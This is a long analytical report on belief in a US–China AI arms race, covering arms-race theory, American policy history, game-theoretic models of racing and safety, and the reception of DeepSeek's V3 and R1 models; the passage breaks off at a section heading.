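# Chinese frontier AI and belief in an AI arms race

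## What an AI arms race is, and what was believed before 2025

The United States and China have the two largest AI industries in the world, and for most of the past decade American officials, politicians and company heads have said the two countries are in a race, often an arms race. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, and several other Chinese companies have done the same since. Belief in a race is older than these releases. By January 2025 the US government had spent more than two years trying to keep advanced chips out of China, and a congressional commission had asked for a crash programme to reach human-level AI first. An account of what the Chinese releases changed has to start with what Americans already believed and the different things people meant by "the AI race".

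### Arms races and the security dilemma

Loosely, an arms race is a contest in which rivals arm faster because each fears the other will get ahead. Scholars of international relations often require a quantitative test as well. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre took his test from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". Wallace also required that the countries have roughly comparable capabilities, that their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, and that the growth come from the military competition itself rather than from domestic causes. On Wallace's figures, defence budgets normally grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, compared with more than 10 per cent, and sometimes 20 or 25, in an arms race. The classic cases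 are the Anglo-German naval race before 1914 and the US–Soviet nuclear build-up.

Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on capability and interdependence, but that military AI did not meet the condition on spending. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, evidently on a narrower count than the $5 billion estimate. That growth of about 31 per cent a year is far above Wallace's threshold, but the threshold applies to military spending as a whole, and AI was still a small part of it.

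Wallace's condition about causes matters more here than the percentages. A navy that grows by 20 per cent a year because shipyards have political influence is not in an arms race, even if its growth alarms other countries. The same applies to AI companies that spend heavily on data centres. If they would have spent the money anyway, to win customers or compete with each other, then China did not cause the spending, whatever their executives say about China.

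Scharre preferred a broader concept, the security dilemma. Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. For example, one government automates its air defences as a precaution, its neighbour sees a threat and does the same, and the first government then has more reason to worry than before. Charles Glaser, another theorist of the subject, pointed out that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both sides poorer and no safer, or fighting a nastier kind of war. Scharre gives the example of poison gas: fear of French work on gas helped to spur Germany's programme in the First World War, and both armies suffered from a weapon that gave neither much advantage.

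AI makes the dilemma harder to manage because satellites can photograph missiles and shipyards, but nobody can count AI capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, in months or benchmark points. The perceived gap is how far behind people believe the Chinese models are, and it is the one governments act on. In the late 1950s, for example, Americans spent heavily to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist.

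### Three contests under one name

According to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), promoters of the race idea want the United States to make the research breakthroughs, set the technology's standards and reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is AI that does most mental work at least as well as capable people. Together with military competition, these goals involve at least three separate contests.

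The military contest is over who best uses AI in weapons, intelligence and command. Having the best model is only part of this, and a country could lead the world in AI research and still do badly. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a July 2025 essay that divides the AI race into several races, identifies slow procurement and a government culture that resists change as the American weakness in the military one.

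Commercial leadership depends on whose models, chips and standards the rest of the world uses. This competition has no end point, and the lead may be worth less than it seems. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI products show few network effects, in which a service becomes more useful as more people join it and so shuts out latecomers. Customers can switch to a cheaper model, and often do. They concede that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether lasting advantages will emerge.

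Being first to AGI is different because that race might have something like a finish line. The argument is that AGI could do AI research, so each generation of systems would build a better one, and a lead of a few months would grow into a decisive military and economic advantage. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would become decisive. They argue that returns to research usually diminish, that hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck, and that the follower would begin its own cycle of self-improvement soon after the leader. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a decisive lead more seriously, but they see it as a reason not to race, because whoever hurries to build such a system may lose control of it.

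These distinctions lead people who all say they want to win the race with China to recommend opposite policies on selling it American AI chips. Someone who expects AGI soon, and expects it to be decisive, wants to deny China the chips. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and Transformer reports him arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones.

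### The models and the Chinese companies

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A model that was at the frontier in early 2024 is far behind it in 2026.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and no one can recall it. Most of the Chinese models relevant to this report are open-weight.

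Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and is one of the cheaper ways for a developer that is behind to catch up. Arbel and Tokson mention that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT, which suggests that its training data included ChatGPT's answers. Those answers could have come from the open web, where they were common by 2024.

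Five Chinese developers come up repeatedly. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University and has raised around $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock market listing. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up.

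### How Americans read the 2017 plan

None of these companies had released a large language model when the American story of an AI race took shape. That story usually starts in July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the plan's goals were for China to be in step with the advanced countries by 2020, to reach a world-leading level in "some technologies and applications" by 2025, and to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

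The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted a first-mover advantage. It also wrote at length about economic growth and an ageing population, and admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and head of a Pentagon advisory board, described China's AI plan to a Washington audience. He said the Chinese would have caught up by 2020, would be better than the United States by 2025, and would dominate by 2030. The first and last of these are fair paraphrases, but the plan's goal for 2025 covered only "some technologies and applications". Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), then presented China's goal as Schmidt's own prediction.

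Schmidt's actual forecast, given later in the same session, was milder. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he assumed that the American lead would last about five years, that the two countries might then be level, and that China was unlikely to have passed the United States by then. He still compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch frightened Washington into founding NASA, and said it did not matter whether fear or leadership got the country to invest. According to Defense One, Schmidt disliked the term "arms race", partly because AI is not a weapon.

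Some people in the military and Silicon Valley scoffed at the plan, according to CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017). But *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in the same month as Schmidt's speech, already treated race rhetoric as a trend with risks of its own. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

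In a 2019 presidential debate, the Democratic candidate Andrew Yang said that the United States was losing the AI arms race to China. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, replied that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better. Similar objections appeared every year or so, but they do not seem to have slowed the spread of the idea.

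### The commission and the chip controls

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the belief official standing. Schmidt chaired its 15 members, who included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, as Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) reported. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, part of the commission's final report of March 2021, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition". They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chipmaking, and expected federal spending to eventually reach hundreds of billions.

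Several of these people stood to gain from what they recommended. Fortune (2020) had already written that Schmidt, who had investments in AI start-ups and a very large holding in Alphabet, appeared to be stoking fears of Chinese dominance. Such interests are a reason to check the claims, but they do not make the claims false. The letter's estimate of China was no more extreme than what Schmidt had said in 2017.

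The commission also recommended export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI technology abroad. Silicon UK's *US To Squeeze Chip Choke Points To Thwart China Ambitions* reported that the commission wanted the United States and its allies to normally refuse China licences for advanced chipmaking tools, and to keep the Chinese chip industry two generations behind. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration moved substantially towards this policy by banning sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the equipment to make such chips. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese chipmakers, and extended the rules to foreign goods made with American technology.

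Allen (2023), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the 2022 controls a reversal of nearly three decades of policy and said they were meant to deny China the future of *military* AI. Transformer's history adds a second motive, the fear that China would reach AGI first. That fear may have motivated some of the officials involved, but the military motive is better documented for 2022. The controls came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and according to the same history, key members of the administration grew increasingly concerned about AGI after that release.

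The first version of the export rules let Nvidia keep selling China slightly slower chips, which the Commerce Department judged to offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to a CSIS paper reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). The government tightened the rules in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025.

The chip controls are the US government action in these years that most clearly followed from belief about China, because without China there would have been no one to deny the chips to. The Pentagon's growing AI budget is a less clear case, since armed forces buy promising technology with or without a rival.

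### 2024: the race becomes a race to AGI

After ChatGPT's release, AGI became the prize in the race. Policy circles in Washington took up the idea that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. The best-known statement of this view was *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, and that the United States should build computing and power capacity on the scale of a trillion dollars. The essay also predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI, which implies that Aschenbrenner thought it had not yet fully done so. Shortly afterwards, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund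 that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published a more diplomatic version the same year. In his version, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and offer them a share of the benefits in return for political reform.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The commission had no money to carry out the program itself. In 2017 an intelligence official had dismissed the same comparison as salesmanship when it was applied to China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argued that no race to AGI was under way even in the summer of 2025. Whether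 China wants such a race is still disputed.

Estimates of the American lead were less steady. In 2017 Schmidt put it at about five years, and in 2021 he called China a peer in many areas. In July 2022, three months before the chip controls, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) advised American experts neither to be complacent about their lead nor to panic. By December 2024, the month after the commission's report, some experts already considered the best Chinese models equal to their American rivals, according to The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions*. The sense of urgency does not seem to have depended much on which estimate was right. People who thought China had drawn level wanted to race, and so did people who thought it was years behind, because they wanted to stay ahead.

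The belief in an AI race was already seven years old when the later Chinese releases appeared, which makes their effect hard to isolate. They could not have created the belief, but they could have strengthened it, spread it to people who had never thought about it, or made the gap seem smaller. The first step in each case is to establish whether beliefs changed, and whether the change was in the belief that there is a race, that it is close, or that AGI is the prize.

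There is also conduct, meaning money spent, laws passed or blocked, and safety tests run or skipped. Scharre worried in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the perception of a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. This is reasonable, but hurried testing has other causes too, and one of Scharre's own examples shows how easily they could be confused. Before a V-22 Osprey crashed in April 2000, killing 19 American servicemembers, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of the aerodynamic effect that caused the crash. The programme's manager blamed the reduced testing on a funding deadline.

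## What race theory predicts when a rival draws close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small game-theoretic model to show how a close race could make AI developers careless. Its central result is that a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, and in 2026 Dario Amodei said much the same about the American lead over China. Later models confirm the result under some conditions and reverse it under others. A quite different argument is that rivals who have drawn level have the most to gain from calling off the race.

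### The leader's margin

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winning AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

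A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by dropping below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore settles at

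*s* = Δ/*e*,

or at complete safety if the margin is at least as large as the enmity.

If enmity is 0.8, a leader with a margin of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster. With a margin of 0.08, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.75 in the closer race, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.67. That would give the follower a far higher expected payoff than the 0.15 it gets from staying behind. The units are arbitrary and the percentages are not forecasts, but the general result is that safety falls in proportion to the margin, even when the leader's technology and dislike of disaster stay the same.

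Real teams would act on the margin they think they have. A leader that is 0.6 ahead but believes it is only 0.08 ahead gives up most of its safety unnecessarily. The leader's margin over the next team also matters regardless of that team's nationality. If an American leader's closest rival is another American company, the prediction doesn't change when a Chinese model climbs from fifth place to third. A more hostile follower could put pressure on the leader from further back, but Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity.

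### Enmity, numbers and information

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. In the example, halving enmity to 0.4 doubles the closely followed leader's safety level to 0.2, and the leader with the large margin can be completely safe.

The number of teams and what they know about each other also matter, and their effects are easiest to see together. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill counts for more than corner-cutting. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

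| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and capability strongly affects who wins. In such a race, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

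The information result is the odd one, since people usually expect openness to calm a rivalry. A team that knows nothing has no particular reason to think that cutting a corner will make the difference. Once it learns that it is weak, it has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong team has to cut corners if another strong team is just behind it. Secrecy would have let it assume that it was comfortably ahead. (If enmity is low and skill counts for little, full openness can be safer than private knowledge.)

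A strong open-weight release both narrows the leader's margin and shows that it has narrowed, because anyone can test the model.

### Followers who gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over time. Two states gain technical knowledge in random steps, and both choose in each period whether to deploy what they have or wait until they understand the technology better. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower waits. The shared risk then rises if the follower catches up, much as in the older model.

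Stafford and colleagues find that when hostility is high and the follower is fairly capable, the follower gambles on technology it does not yet understand, because waiting would probably mean defeat. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the shared risk falls. Danger is therefore low while the follower has no hope of winning and high once it can win only by cutting corners, and it may drop again when the two are level.

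In the same model, safety research could raise the total risk. In one worked example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent, but both can hold back at first if that chance is above about 20 per cent. A modest safety improvement could therefore lead both states to deploy.

Some experimental evidence supports the prediction that a follower will gamble on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* derives this behaviour mathematically, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a race game also chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. The game was idealised, so it is better evidence about how people react than about how a company with lawyers and a safety department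 behaves.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, stay closer to the original model but add luck. In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, whereas here a higher score only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on a quantity called decisiveness. If two states are equal and one lowers its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 55 per cent when decisiveness is 2, 65 per cent when it is 6, and 88 per cent when it is 20. When decisiveness is low, states mostly refrain from cutting safety, even with a rival close behind, because doing so improves their odds only slightly.

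This affects whether openness is safer. In the paper's main example, which has high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6, partly because states that can see they are far behind stop taking risks. Above 6, public knowledge is more dangerous. In an extension, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, as seems likely when many developers deploy powerful models. Both sides then spend less on safety, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

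Decisiveness corresponds fairly well to the distinction between a commercial contest and a race to AGI. A company that expects a few months' lead to settle everything has far more to gain from a rushed release than one that thinks AI is an ordinary market, where customers come and go. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could by itself raise the risk, and they compare it to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the remaining work would take. It then increased its spending enormously, and by their account safety got a smaller share.

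### The case for stopping when level

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, a commentary carried by the Institute for Law and AI, Goldstein and Salib (2025) draw the opposite lesson, that closeness is a reason to cooperate. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might sensibly run, but two runners who start together should agree to cancel the race.

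Suppose, using invented numbers, that global dominance is worth 10 to a state, domination by its rival −100, and the present balance of power 0. A state with a 95 per cent chance of winning the race expects to gain 4.5, but at 50 per cent it expects to lose 45. It should prefer a truce whenever its chance of winning is below about 91 per cent, and its chance falls well below that when a rival draws level.

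Goldstein and Salib also consider races with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. They argue that near a tie, extra investment gains a state very little, and the rival can match it anyway. This part of the argument seems weaker, because if small leads grow into large ones, a state that looks ahead will value a small lead for what it may become, and it can gain one with the least investment at the start of the race.

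Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on parity. They accept the premises of people who want to race, which are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and want to survive. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. Losing control of a system that can defeat every army would also be disastrous, and whoever did control it could take over their own country. Katzke and Futerman argue that if governments understand all this, each would prefer that nobody builds it.

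Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which racing is the best choice only if the other side races too. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the other side does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. They therefore believe that imperfect verification could be enough, especially as the data centres would be hard to hide.

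Like Armstrong and colleagues, they do not think a close race is safe. They write that China might refrain from attacking an American project if it expected to win, but only in a race so close that there would be no time left for safety.

### Which assumptions decide it

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Armstrong and colleagues work out what each team does on its own, while Goldstein and Salib ask what agreement both sides would sign. The most dangerous race to run could easily be a close one, which could also be the best kind to cancel. Goldstein and Salib say that if winning and losing were the only options, both runners should "run like mad".

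Much therefore depends on whether the two governments can make an agreement and check it. Secrecy can be protective in the original model, but here it becomes a problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. The size of the gap between leader and follower may also matter. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and the follower gives up one dangerous technology. They find that when the prize for winning is large, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap.

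The payoffs matter just as much. If racing alone were worth 9.5 in the trust dilemma above, instead of 2, a state would need to be two-thirds sure of its rival before holding back. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust justifies holding back. Someone who expects America to win a race quickly and safely is in effect claiming that racing alone is worth more than 10. Katzke and Futerman give their own example of a rational state that builds superintelligence because it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead and a 20 per cent chance that China will build the technology if it does not.

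Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, vary these assumptions in a single model. Two states each choose to race or pause, and if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The key variable is how bad losing control would be, measured in multiples of the value of a safe victory. The outcomes below follow from their formulas if the winner takes everything and luck plays only a small part. "One ahead" means that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

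| Cost of losing control | Rivals level | One ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 2 | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the top row, where losing control is one and a half times as bad as victory is good, a leader that would have paused starts to race when its rival draws level, which is the older prediction. In the row where losing control is twice as bad, parity makes a mutual pause possible, roughly as Goldstein and Salib would hope. The rows differ only in this ratio, which nobody can measure. *Racing to the Precipice* in effect sets the ratio to zero, since a disaster in its model is never worse than defeat by a hated rival, so it is not surprising that its teams race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study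 (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risk to the payoffs could create conditions for cooperation.

A Chinese release that shrinks the perceived gap with the United States could push two equally rational people in opposite directions if one fears losing control of AI more than the other does. Americans' beliefs about the danger of AI may therefore matter as much as their beliefs about China.

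### Sputnik and the missile gap

The race models in *Racing to the Precipice*, *Safety Not Guaranteed* and the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues are of very little use for predicting spending, because they take capabilities, budgets or the pace of research as given and let states choose only how careful to be. The Cold War is a better guide to how fear of a rival affects investment.

Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that before Sputnik's launch on 4 October 1957, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch, Eisenhower raised the priority of the delayed American satellite project. A test failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. According to RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Eisenhower argued that year that a lasting gap would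 threaten American leadership and security. NASA received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966. The Soviet lead in satellites was real. The phrase "Sputnik moment" came back as a slogan in January 2025.

The missile gap was not real. In the month Sputnik launched, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force, which would operate America's long-range missiles, privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, the Soviet Union had 4 to America's 40. Khrushchev had hoped that the Americans would think they were beaten and give way. Instead they built more missiles, and by 1965 they had over 1,000.

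The false estimate very probably sped up the early missile building. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as the cause, though they offer the case as an illustration and do not try to separate its effect from other pressures on the defence budget. The later growth is harder to explain this way, because the American arsenal grew about twenty-five-fold after the government had learned that it was ahead. Officials may have ordered some of those missiles while they still believed in the gap, but probably not all of them.

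Fear of a German atomic bomb similarly drove the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later regretted supporting it, because the Germans had not come close to building one. Yet the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A false belief about a rival can evidently start a programme that may continue even after the belief is corrected.

A correction may also take longer for AI, because it is much harder to count than missiles. The missile case is weaker evidence about caution, because a large, hurried build-up is not the same as skipping safety tests.

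### What to look for

The theories and the history give some predictions that the record since January 2025 can test:

- **Investment, if fear of China drives it:** companies and governments raise their spending plans soon after a Chinese release narrows the perceived gap, and by more than they had already announced.
- **Investment, if the fear fades:** plans come down when new measurements show China further behind. The missile gap suggests that they may not, so continued spending would be weak evidence either way.
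- **Caution among leaders:** American developers shorten their tests or release models earlier when their perceived lead shrinks, and take more time when it grows. The effect is strongest in companies that expect AGI to be decisive.
- **Caution among followers:** if Stafford and colleagues are right about hostile rivals, Chinese developers take the larger risks while they are behind but within reach, and become more careful as they draw level.
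- **Restraint at parity:** the two governments open serious talks, or accept checks on each other, as the gap closes. If they see no way to check an agreement, both race instead.
- **Domestic competition as the real cause:** American companies react just as strongly to a release by another American company as to an equally good Chinese one.

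## DeepSeek-R1 and the reaction of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and other reasoning tests. A week later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value in a day, and Americans in business and politics were talking of a "Sputnik moment". Many people came away believing that China was close behind, which was a reason to invest more in AI, and that frontier AI was cheap, which was a reason to invest less.

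### From V3 to the market fall

A month earlier, DeepSeek had published the cost figure that caused much of the alarm. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters that uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a lot of computation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed comparably to leading American models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The H800 was one of the slower chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

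R1 is V3's base model with a second stage of training, described in the company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model practised on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. It tried each problem 16 times, and the training made it more likely to repeat what it had done in attempts that scored above the average for that problem. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only this way, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the developers added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training.

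OpenAI had introduced this kind of reasoning model in September 2024 with o1, which showed users only its final answer. R1 also showed its reasoning. Amodei suspected, in his late January essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that this was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention.

Over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On Monday Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history* reported that the previous record for a one-day loss was about $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported that the chipmaker Broadcom also fell by 17 per cent and Oracle, a partner in Trump's new data centre project, by 14 per cent. Nvidia's shares rose by about 9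 per cent the next day.

Investors could have read the $5.576 million figure at any time in the previous month. Only R1, the app and the publicity were new, so the date of the market's fall is a poor guide to when Chinese AI improved.

### What $5.6 million paid for

Journalists often mistook the training cost of DeepSeek's V3 for that of R1. For example, Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that DeepSeek said it had trained R1 for less than $6 million. DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1's own training stage only in September 2025, when it put the cost at $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

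DeepSeek's stated cost for V3 covered only the rent of the chips for the final, successful training run. The company disclosed that it had excluded earlier research and test runs. The Stanford researcher Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, points out that the figure also left out the purchase of the chips and other infrastructure. Mok cites reports that DeepSeek owned 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, worth close to $80 million, and 50,000 H800s. He prices the H800s at another $50 million, which looks like a slip, since it would make them $1,000 each. Amodei, who had seen reports of a mix of 50,000 H100s, H800s and H20s, put their cost at about $1 billion. If either report is right, the final training run used about 4 per cent of the company's chips.

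The excluded experiments can be large. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open American model, criticises the habit of quoting a single dollar figure and gives DeepSeek's as the example. To choose one setting for one stage of Olmo's later training, its developers ran four versions for 36 hours on 256 chips each. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what DeepSeek listed for all of V3's post-training. The main training of the largest Olmo 3 model would have cost $2.75 million by DeepSeek's way of counting, though it is much smaller than V3 and was never at the frontier.

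The $5.6 million figure was probably accurate for the final training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size should need 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The mistake was to compare the cost of that run with American companies' total spending on data centres. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so on a like-for-like basis V3 cost perhaps a fifth or a tenth as much.

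Amodei went further and argued that V3's cost was no surprise. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it resembled, and he judged it worse than them by a factor of about two in computing terms, so a cost eight times lower would have been "on trend". His conclusion depends heavily on which model V3 is compared with. RUSI quotes an estimate of $78 million for GPT-4o, which is 14 times V3's cost and would put DeepSeek ahead of Amodei's trend. As the head of a competitor, Amodei also had a commercial interest in the answer, but he called V3's engineering innovations genuine and impressive.

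### Why R1 was weak evidence of parity

R1 matched o1, a model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. Sheehan and Winter-Levy, two Carnegie Endowment researchers, pointed out at the time in an interview, *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), that OpenAI had already developed a successor, o3, and that early reports put it far ahead of o1.

Catching up was also unusually easy at the time. According to Amodei, every company was still spending very little on the new reasoning stage, and raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. For a while, therefore, any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected this to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions on that stage. The figure of $294,000 that DeepSeek later gave fits his description.

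R1 did best on tests with checkable answers, which is what it had trained on. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the model could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and that it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. Amodei thought Claude remained far ahead in practical coding. R1's safeguards were also a weak point. Its developers rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, and Mok reports that one security firm found R1 four times as likely as o1 to write insecure code.

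Some of R1's ability may also have come from American models. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. In answering reviewers of the published paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training data from the web contained AI-written text. One reviewer told Scientific American that he couldn't completely rule out copying, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method was good enough without it.

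R1 was still impressive. Sheehan said that DeepSeek had finished an initial version only a couple of months after OpenAI's release, much faster than Chinese companies had caught up before. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could follow closely, but much weaker evidence that one could lead.

### One event, several lessons

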